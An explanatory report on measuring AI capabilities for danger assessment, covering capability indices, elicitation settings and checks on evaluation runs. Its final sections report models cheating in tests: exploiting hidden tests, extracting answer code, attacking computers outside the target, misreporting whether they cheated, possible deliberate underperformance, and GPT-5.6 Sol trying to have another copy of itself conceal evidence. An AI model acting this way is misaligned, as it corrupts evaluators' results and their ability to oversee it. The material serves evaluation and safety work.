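AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned only to predict the next word, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

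Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material is stronger evidence, because such material would be less necessary if every skill improved together. This evidence is not conclusive, since training on one specialised task may still help with others.

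A better test would give models an unusual task that they had not seen in training and check whether their results matched their general scores. A close match would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders do not know what developers trained their models on, so they cannot be sure whether a task is new to a model. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention, which could make mismatches seem more common than they are.

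One candidate is the board game in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Epoch AI chose it partly because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. Models play repeatedly and take notes, and the benchmark measures whether they improve. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which they have since banned. If they had missed this, they might have taken the scores as evidence of general ability.

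### Accounts with more than one dimension

Researchers who look for separate abilities disagree on how many there are. Zhu lists earlier studies that found one, three and eight factors. The number depends on the statistical rule and on the models and benchmarks included.

#### ADeLe's 18 scales

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", avoids this problem by fixing the abilities in advance. The method, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, has 18 scales for abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. It works in three steps:

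1. Rate how much of each ability a question demands.
2. Find how each model's success falls as the demand for each ability rises, which gives the model a profile.
3. Compare the profile with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

The ADeLe Team tested these predictions on 15 models. It measured accuracy as the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted success than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy averaged about 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from unfamiliar tasks. The small drop is encouraging, because an evaluator of danger often has to predict performance on something new. However, the 15 models are now old, with OpenAI's o1 among the strongest, and success on single questions differs from success on an agent task lasting hours.

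The ADeLe Team also criticizes factor analysis for detecting only abilities on which the tested models differ, and the same criticism applies to principal components. If all the models lack an ability, it explains none of the differences between their scores, so no factor will represent it. This is a serious limitation when assessing danger, because an ability to carry out a complete attack would not appear in the analysis until some models had acquired it.

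The team also criticizes indexes like Epoch AI's because their scale changes depending on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Fixed scales are less affected by this, but they depend on someone choosing the right abilities at the start.

#### A four-axis version of the Epoch index

In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended its index to four abilities per model so that they could put people and models on the same scales. A single scale could not do this. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern.

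Their formula adapts the S-shaped curve from the original index:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from guessing, θ₁ to θ₄ are the model's four abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the weights that a particular benchmark gives them, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
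- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** GPQA, FrontierMath and the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge
- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro
- **Legacy question answering:** older tests that are now mostly saturated

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. It also suggests that hazardous knowledge correlates with ordinary scientific knowledge, while the ability to carry out long tasks is separate. If so, a high science score would be a reasonable warning about what a model knows but a weaker guide to what it can do with that knowledge.

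The axes are less certain than their names suggest. The data contained only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs of the analysis at first found different sets of axes. To get more consistent results, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill, and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently.

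The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. That may be wrong for an attack, which could fail if even one necessary skill is missing. The researchers tried a version that required every skill at once, but it did not produce a stable result.

### Epoch AI's separate cyber index

Calculating a second index from one field alone shows more directly what a general score misses. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the institute does this for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The mathematics and software engineering indices use benchmarks that are already in the general index. This would not work for cybersecurity because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model's general score is only indirect evidence about its ability to attack computers.

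Epoch AI builds the cyber index as follows:

1. Add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general ones and fit them all together.
2. Keep the resulting difficulty and slope of each benchmark.
3. Estimate each model's capability again, using only its cybersecurity scores.
4. Put the results on the general index's scale.

A model that scores 160 on the cyber index and 155 on the general one does as well on the cybersecurity tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. Comparing the two scores can reveal a model that is unusually strong at cybersecurity, or a developer whose models used to do worse on these tests than their general scores predicted and now do better.

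Comparing Epoch AI's cybersecurity index with its general index cannot show whether AI models as a whole are improving faster at cybersecurity than at other things. Epoch AI scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, which removes any faster rise shared by all models. Detecting such a rise requires the original test results.

Epoch AI published its first cyber results in June 2026, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* Using about 15 benchmarks, it placed GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity since early 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead.

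Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model can write an exploit for a known flaw. Only one focuses explicitly on defence, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The cyber index can therefore hide differences between skills, as a general index can, though within a smaller field. For example, a model could be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them without its score showing the difference.

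Faulty tests also affect the result. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws in the benchmark allow the kind of attack that counts as success, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score.

### Correlations that disappear when more models are added

In 2024, Ren and colleagues examined whether benchmarks described as measures of safety were measuring general ability. They concluded that scores on around half were closely correlated with general ability. Developers could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

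The paper's most relevant results are on dangerous knowledge. General ability had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.81 for chemistry. (The paper reports these correlations as negative because it reverses the scores so that higher means safer.) General ability was only weakly linked to resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. More capable models were, if anything, slightly less resistant.

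The figures for dangerous knowledge are good evidence that it rises with general ability, but they probably overstate how well one predicts the other among similar models. The panel ranged from a very small Qwen model to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and a wide range of sizes raises correlations. WMDP also tests knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

A later audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), shows that such figures can be unreliable when they come from only a few models. It ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work.

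Two correlations between test scores were much weaker with more models. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge tended to score as less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The correlation between general knowledge and the same R-Judge measure fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

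Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from their 18 models. In a quarter of the groups, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative, even though it was close to zero across all 18. The full-set correlation also ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out, so even 18 models were too few for a precise estimate.

The link between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks did hold up, with a correlation of 0.72 after an adjustment for general knowledge. This is not very surprising, because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a good score may reflect incompetence as well as restraint. Wang and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory because they planned the later stages after seeing the earlier results.

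If two benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between them in a sample of n models will vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for 7 models and 0.24 for 18. Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, for which the standard deviation is 0.5. Its median correlation of 0.73 is less variable because it summarises 105 pairs, but the correlation for any one pair could be far off. An evaluator who has run a new test of dangerous capability on only six or seven models therefore has too little data to claim that a general score predicts the result.

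## Setting the model up to show what it can do

A low score on a test of dangerous capability is reassuring only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. An evaluator can lower the score by testing a version that refuses, wording the instructions badly, leaving out a tool or ending the test too early. Small losses also compound. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance would together preserve only 63% if their effects were independent (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). They acknowledge that real settings interact, so a good choice of one may partly make up for a bad choice of another.

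Most of these mistakes leave signs in the transcripts, which are logs of what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. A score alone does not show whether a model tried and failed or never tried.

### Model version and refusals

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) recommends testing the strongest version of a model, or explaining why the chosen version should do best. It also recommends some fine-tuning so that the model at least follows instructions and uses its tools properly.

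Published research often tests models that are weaker than the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models. Among the papers whose models they could place on Epoch AI's capability index, the median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Some researchers tested an old model, and others tested a cheaper one when a stronger model from the same family was available.

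The size of this gap is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the test, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the other dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The audit also does not show that a stronger model would have changed any paper's conclusion. However, an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested. These abstracts could easily mislead someone looking for evidence that AI cannot yet do something dangerous.

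Refusals hide whether a model could have done the task, so evaluators measuring capability should use a version with refusals switched off. Testing the safeguards requires the version that users will get.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows how easily refusals can go unnoticed. UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymised models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and submit it. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of B4's messages were refusals, which it typically entered into the tool for submitting flags, so the length could be mistaken for persistent effort. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted.

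Refusals can also go unnoticed when a model scores fairly well. B5, the same developer's newest model, solved 55% of the tasks at least once, but 31% of its transcripts contained a warning that the request might violate the developer's usage policy.

Some models gave up without openly refusing. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for someone else to follow. The usual signs were long messages and few tool calls, and these became more common as an attempt went on. UK AISI found these cases by reading a sample of transcripts, searching for set phrases and having another model label individual messages. Scanning 90 long transcripts with the model cost about £300. According to NIST, the US standards agency, UK AISI has since worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this kind of analysis.

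### Prompt

An agent's standing instructions should tell it which tools it has, how they work, and that nobody will answer its questions. UK AISI's instructions were 144 words long and also told the agent to be creative and tenacious. If an agent keeps asking for confirmation or trying to use a tool that does not exist, the prompt is probably at fault. METR also warns that a bug can cut off part of the task description before it reaches the model.

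Rewording a task can change whether a model answers correctly, even when the meaning stays the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured this on six benchmarks with more than twenty models. They had a model rewrite each question in several ways and used other models to reject versions that changed the meaning. They calculated each question's accessibility, A, as the share of wordings that the tested model answered correctly. A model's accessibility profile is the set of these values for all the questions.

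Two numbers summarise a profile for someone who tries k different wordings:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Access@k is the chance that a model answers a question correctly in at least one of k wordings, and Reliable@k is the chance that it does so in all of them. Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly however they are worded and always fails the rest, while another answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Both have an average accessibility of 50%. The first model has an Access@5 and a Reliable@5 of 50%, while the second has an Access@5 of 97% and a Reliable@5 of 3%.

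The measure of success that matters for danger depends on the threat model. A model needs to succeed only once to help someone who can keep rephrasing a question and recognise a right answer, but it must be reliable to help someone who would be exposed by a single mistake.

Faghih and colleagues found that in 53% of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average accessibility, the model with the higher Access@5 had the lower Reliable@5. They also compared five attempts with different wordings to five attempts with the same wording. In 11 of 12 comparisons, varying the wording significantly raised the chance of at least one success (by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points) and lowered the chance of succeeding every time.

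Most of the models were small, and they answered single questions or made tool calls instead of working for hours. An agent on a long task might recover from an awkward instruction, or it might misread it and waste the whole attempt. Still, varying the wording takes almost no effort, so an evaluator who plans to run a danger task ten times should spread the attempts over several wordings.

### Scaffold and tools

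GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 show how much a scaffold can change a score. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the model must work out, and the score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, for the same model on the same private games.

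The scaffolds differed mainly in what the model could remember. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning from one step to the next. When the record grew too long, this harness used compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

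| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, but this has little effect on the gap, which is still 35.9 points at maximum effort. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

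OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol thought for a long time before each action and made little progress. The official harness was discarding Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

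OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it tested Sol only on public games. ARC Prize's results for Astra on private games are stronger evidence that the settings matter.

The 62.7% figure compares Astra with other developers' models when all of them use the same simple interface. The 99.9% figure measures how well Astra does with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. The second figure matters more for assessing danger, because OpenAI uses these features in its own products and offers them to outside programmers. Astra had no tools for writing and running code in either case, though ARC Prize tried such tools in a separate set-up.

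Mixing the two kinds of result exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large gain, but of 55 points rather than 92.

A change of scaffold can also have a small effect that differs between models. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. These are the resulting 50% time horizons:

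| Model | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

METR compared each model's scores task by task and found significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better with Vivaria. If the two scaffolds were equally good, two or more of the five comparisons would be significant at the usual 5% threshold only about 2% of the time. METR therefore has reasonable grounds to think these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The change for Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks just as large in minutes but was not significant.

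The difference nearly disappeared on METR's revised suite. For example, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 minutes with Inspect. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a scaffold that works well for one model or set of tasks will work well for another, and they should try at least two scaffolds before testing for dangerous capabilities.

A poor fit often shows in how the agent uses its tools. In UK AISI's set-up, almost every message from an agent should have included a tool call, but for three of the nine models fewer than 75% did. After each message without one, the scaffold prompted the model to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the record. UK AISI thought better prompts might have helped. Other signs are repeated tool errors, or an agent that uses one tool for everything when a better one is available.

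### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. High effort is the natural starting point for a test of dangerous capability, since a person who wants to cause harm can usually select it too. Higher effort does not always cost more. With the Standard harness, Astra's run cost $26,098 at maximum effort and $48,090 at medium effort.

More reasoning does not always help, though. Astra scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning, so an evaluator who tried only those two settings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about reasoning. Faghih and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in Qwen3, a family of open models, lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 3 points on average. Reasoning made 25% of the questions more accessible and 32% less accessible. The best way to choose a setting is to try several on practice tasks.

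The evaluator then has to check that the setting worked. UK AISI set reasoning to high for all the reasoning models in its study, but two of them hardly reasoned, judging by their token counts. UK AISI's scaffold also omitted earlier reasoning from the model's input at the next step, much as the ARC-AGI-3 harness did. The results may therefore have understated what those models could do, although nobody has measured by how much.

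Readers of published studies usually cannot check whether a model's reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models stated this. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting such settings.

### Token budget

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use per attempt. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that common limits were too low for recent models. UK AISI and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private cybersecurity tasks with much higher limits. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were unsolved within 10 million tokens but solved within 50 million.

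The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. UK AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, raising the limit to 100 million would add about 5 more points, at up to twice the cost per attempt.

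These costs are manageable for one model. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

A small budget also understates time horizons, because longer tasks need more tokens and hit the limit first. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. With the larger budget, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year. Newer models benefited more from the extra tokens, so the smaller budget had understated their progress.

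Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
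| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. UK AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is small, yet extra tokens made almost no difference. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

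An evaluator can see the effect of the token budget without running a separate test at each limit. McFadyen and colleagues ran one set of long attempts and recorded how many tokens each had used when it first succeeded. They could then plot the share that had succeeded by 1 million tokens, 10 million and so on. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget.

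If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measured the remaining growth as follows:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Growth in a model's score can be measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and one study classed growth below 1 point as weak. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million, its growth is 2 ÷ log₁₀(2) ≈ 6.6 points, so the evaluator should raise the token limit. All ten models in the study, tested on UK AISI's 71 cybersecurity tasks, were still above 1 point at 50 million tokens. However, the threshold is very sensitive to chance, because with 355 attempts per model, two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough to exceed it.

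A model's performance can level off on one task but keep improving on another as it uses more tokens. In April 2026, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on the institute's simulated computer networks. McFadyen and colleagues found that a newer version of the model levelled off before that limit on one of these networks.

Irregular proposes using cost per success to choose a token budget. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. Cost per success is high when the budget is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. An attacker with little money might choose the budget where cost per success is lowest. That budget is a poor place to stop when looking for the upper limit of a model's ability, because a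 wealthy attacker might pay ten times as much for one success.

If the transcripts show attempts ending while the agent is still making progress, the token budget is probably too small. More tokens are unlikely to help an agent that has been repeating itself for hours. A larger budget also helps little when the tasks are too easy. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrower cybersecurity suite, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

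### Number of attempts

Repeating a test makes the average success rate more precise and can reveal tasks that the model solves only occasionally. UK AISI gave each of its nine models ten attempts per task and reported the share of tasks solved at least once. That share can only grow with more attempts, so it means little unless the evaluator also reports how many there were. It is best to report the average success rate as well, because a task solved once in ten attempts otherwise counts the same as one solved every time.

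A model can also submit several answers within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999, but stopped an attempt if three answers in a row were essentially the same. Scores were between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam) higher than when only the first answer counted.

Part of that gain depended on telling the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without) and not significant on the other three benchmarks.

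Whether to give the model feedback should depend on the harm being tested. Someone attacking a computer can often see at once whether an exploit has worked, so feedback is realistic there, but a person following a laboratory procedure may not learn of a mistake for days. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model received no feedback. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, because models sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The higher score therefore overstates how well the model would serve a user who cannot recognise the right answer.

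Transcripts help separate ability from luck. METR advises looking closely at tasks where scores vary widely between attempts, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The instructions may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing, or the model may be guessing. If many submissions are guesses, the evaluator should limit the number of answers or make the task harder to guess.

### When to stop improving the set-up

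An evaluator can always try one more prompt or tool, and UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such changes improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computation. But when an evaluator tries many set-ups, the best score tends to overstate the model's ability. Suppose 20 set-ups would each succeed on half of all possible tasks. On a sample of 100 tasks, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If these variations are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, although its true success rate is 50%.

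The remedy is to tune the set-up on one set of tasks and report the result on another. METR calls these the development set and the test set in its guidelines. UK AISI likewise asks researchers in its protocol to prevent information from leaking between the two sets and to account for differences between them. It also asks for a fixed baseline, a small pilot study and a record of changes that did not help.

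METR's procedure starts with reading failed attempts on the development set and sorting them by cause. The cause determines what the evaluator may do if the same kind of failure appears in the final test:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious, with an easy fix that would work on any task | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success |
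| Real, with no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off, where a fix for one task may cause problems on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or leave it as a failure after a reasonable effort to fix it on the development set |

Evaluators can stop tuning when they have dealt with all the spurious failures and all the major causes of other failures. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important causes. They should then be able to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team would test this claim by trying to improve the results.

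This rule is sensible, but METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Counting a refusal as a success is also very cautious, because the model might have failed the task anyway. Rerunning the task with refusals switched off gives a more accurate score.

If the score is much higher on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator may have tuned the set-up too closely to the development set. METR suggests trying a less specialised set-up on the test set to see whether it does better. Any decision to stop improving the set-up is also only temporary. UK AISI has listed new agent frameworks and new elicitation methods among the reasons to test a model again after its release.

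### Checking the set-up on a familiar benchmark

Before trusting a low score on a dangerous-capability test, an evaluator can run the same set-up on a general benchmark where the model's usual score is known. If other testers report 70% and the evaluator gets 55% on 100 tasks, something is probably wrong with the set-up, because chance would normally move a score of 70% by only 4 or 5 points. A shortfall of 5 points would be much weaker evidence of a problem.

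METR recommends a similar check, in which the evaluator runs the whole procedure on an older, familiar model such as GPT-4 and checks that the score is in line with expectations. A new model should also be at least as good as its predecessors at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools. The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall as tasks get harder. If a capable model often fails easy tasks, the evaluator should look for a fault before running anything else.

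OpenAI's investigation of ARC-AGI-3 began in a similar way. Its researchers doubted Sol's score of 7.8% because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished long video games. A benchmark of short questions would not have exposed the fault, because a harness that discards reasoning between steps does little damage when a task has only one step. The familiar benchmark should therefore resemble the danger test in length, tools and budget. For example, a long software task is a better check than a science quiz for a test of attacks on computer networks.

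Comparing a model's score with a published one is fair only if the test conditions match. McFadyen and colleagues warn that their scores outside cybersecurity are not directly comparable with published ones, because they used larger budgets and sometimes only a sample of the tasks. A saturated benchmark is also a weak check on the set-up, since a model may score well even with a poor one.

A good result on ordinary mathematics or programming questions does not show that the set-up will work on dangerous tasks, because such questions rarely provoke refusals and a model could deliberately underperform only on the danger test. The evaluator still has to read the transcripts of the danger test. If they show that the model understood the task, used its tools and kept trying within an ample budget, a low score is much better evidence that it lacked the ability.

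## Checking the runs for cheating, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance

Even with a good set-up, a recorded pass may not mean that the model did the task, and a recorded failure may not mean that it couldn't. The main causes of false results call for different checks:

| Cause | Effect | How evaluators look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cheated | False pass | Read the transcripts, using software to pick out suspicious ones |
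| The model saw the answer in training | False pass | Ask it to recite the solution, or compare its scores on public and private tasks |
| The scoring tests miss errors | False pass | Have skilled people inspect the tests and the solutions that passed |
| The scoring tests demand something the instructions leave out | False failure | Inspect the tasks that strong models keep failing |
| The model underperformed on purpose | False failure | Train a copy on a correct example and compare the two versions |

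### Catching a model that cheats

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. One common defence is to score the work with hidden tests, so that the model cannot write a program that handles only the tested cases. But when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

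Evaluators therefore have to read the record of what the model did. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

Cheating is common enough that runs need to be checked for it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers other than the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates based on 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the differences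 among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

UK AISI counted these attempts with a language model that read each run and labelled individual actions. UK AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by using cases that staff had found by hand. It still treats the rates as lower bounds. Staff also review transcripts by hand before UK AISI publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated those results.

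Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking the run. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because it often didn't mention the cheating. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

The transcript may also become less trustworthy. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. For an evaluator, this means at least keeping the logs where the agent cannot edit them.

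A fall in detected cheating from one version of a model to the next is hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

On METR's standard scaffold, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested. METR calculated its 50% time horizon under three rules:

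| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times. It passes once honestly, fails twice honestly and cheats in the other three attempts. Its success rate is 1 in 6 if cheating counts as failure, 1 in 3 if the evaluator drops the cheating runs, and 4 in 6 if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats in all six attempts at another task, its success rate is 0% under the first rule and 100% under the third. The second rule leaves no attempts to score, so the task drops out of the data.

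This happened to several of METR's long tasks, which matter most because a strong model passes nearly all the short ones. The suite already had few long tasks, so those that remained gave little evidence about where Sol's success rate falls to 50%. That is why the upper limit is so high, at 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Each rule also makes an assumption about what the model would have done if it had worked honestly:

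- **Counting cheating as failure** assumes that the model would have failed. This understates its ability if it could have done the work but found a shortcut first.
- **Dropping the runs** assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in its honest attempts at similar tasks. This overstates its ability if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, which seems likely.
- **Counting cheating as success** assumes that the shortcut shows the skill that the task was meant to test. Stealing an answer may take real hacking skill, but it is not evidence that a model can do a week of machine learning research.

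The first rule is the most sensible for a published score because it gives credit only for work done as instructed. The resulting score is not a guaranteed minimum, though, since any cheating METR missed still counts as a pass.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas changing the shape of the curve moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of only about 1.5. Two of the three are far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. METR says the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have got different figures from the same model and tasks.

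The choice of rule changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR had to use other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

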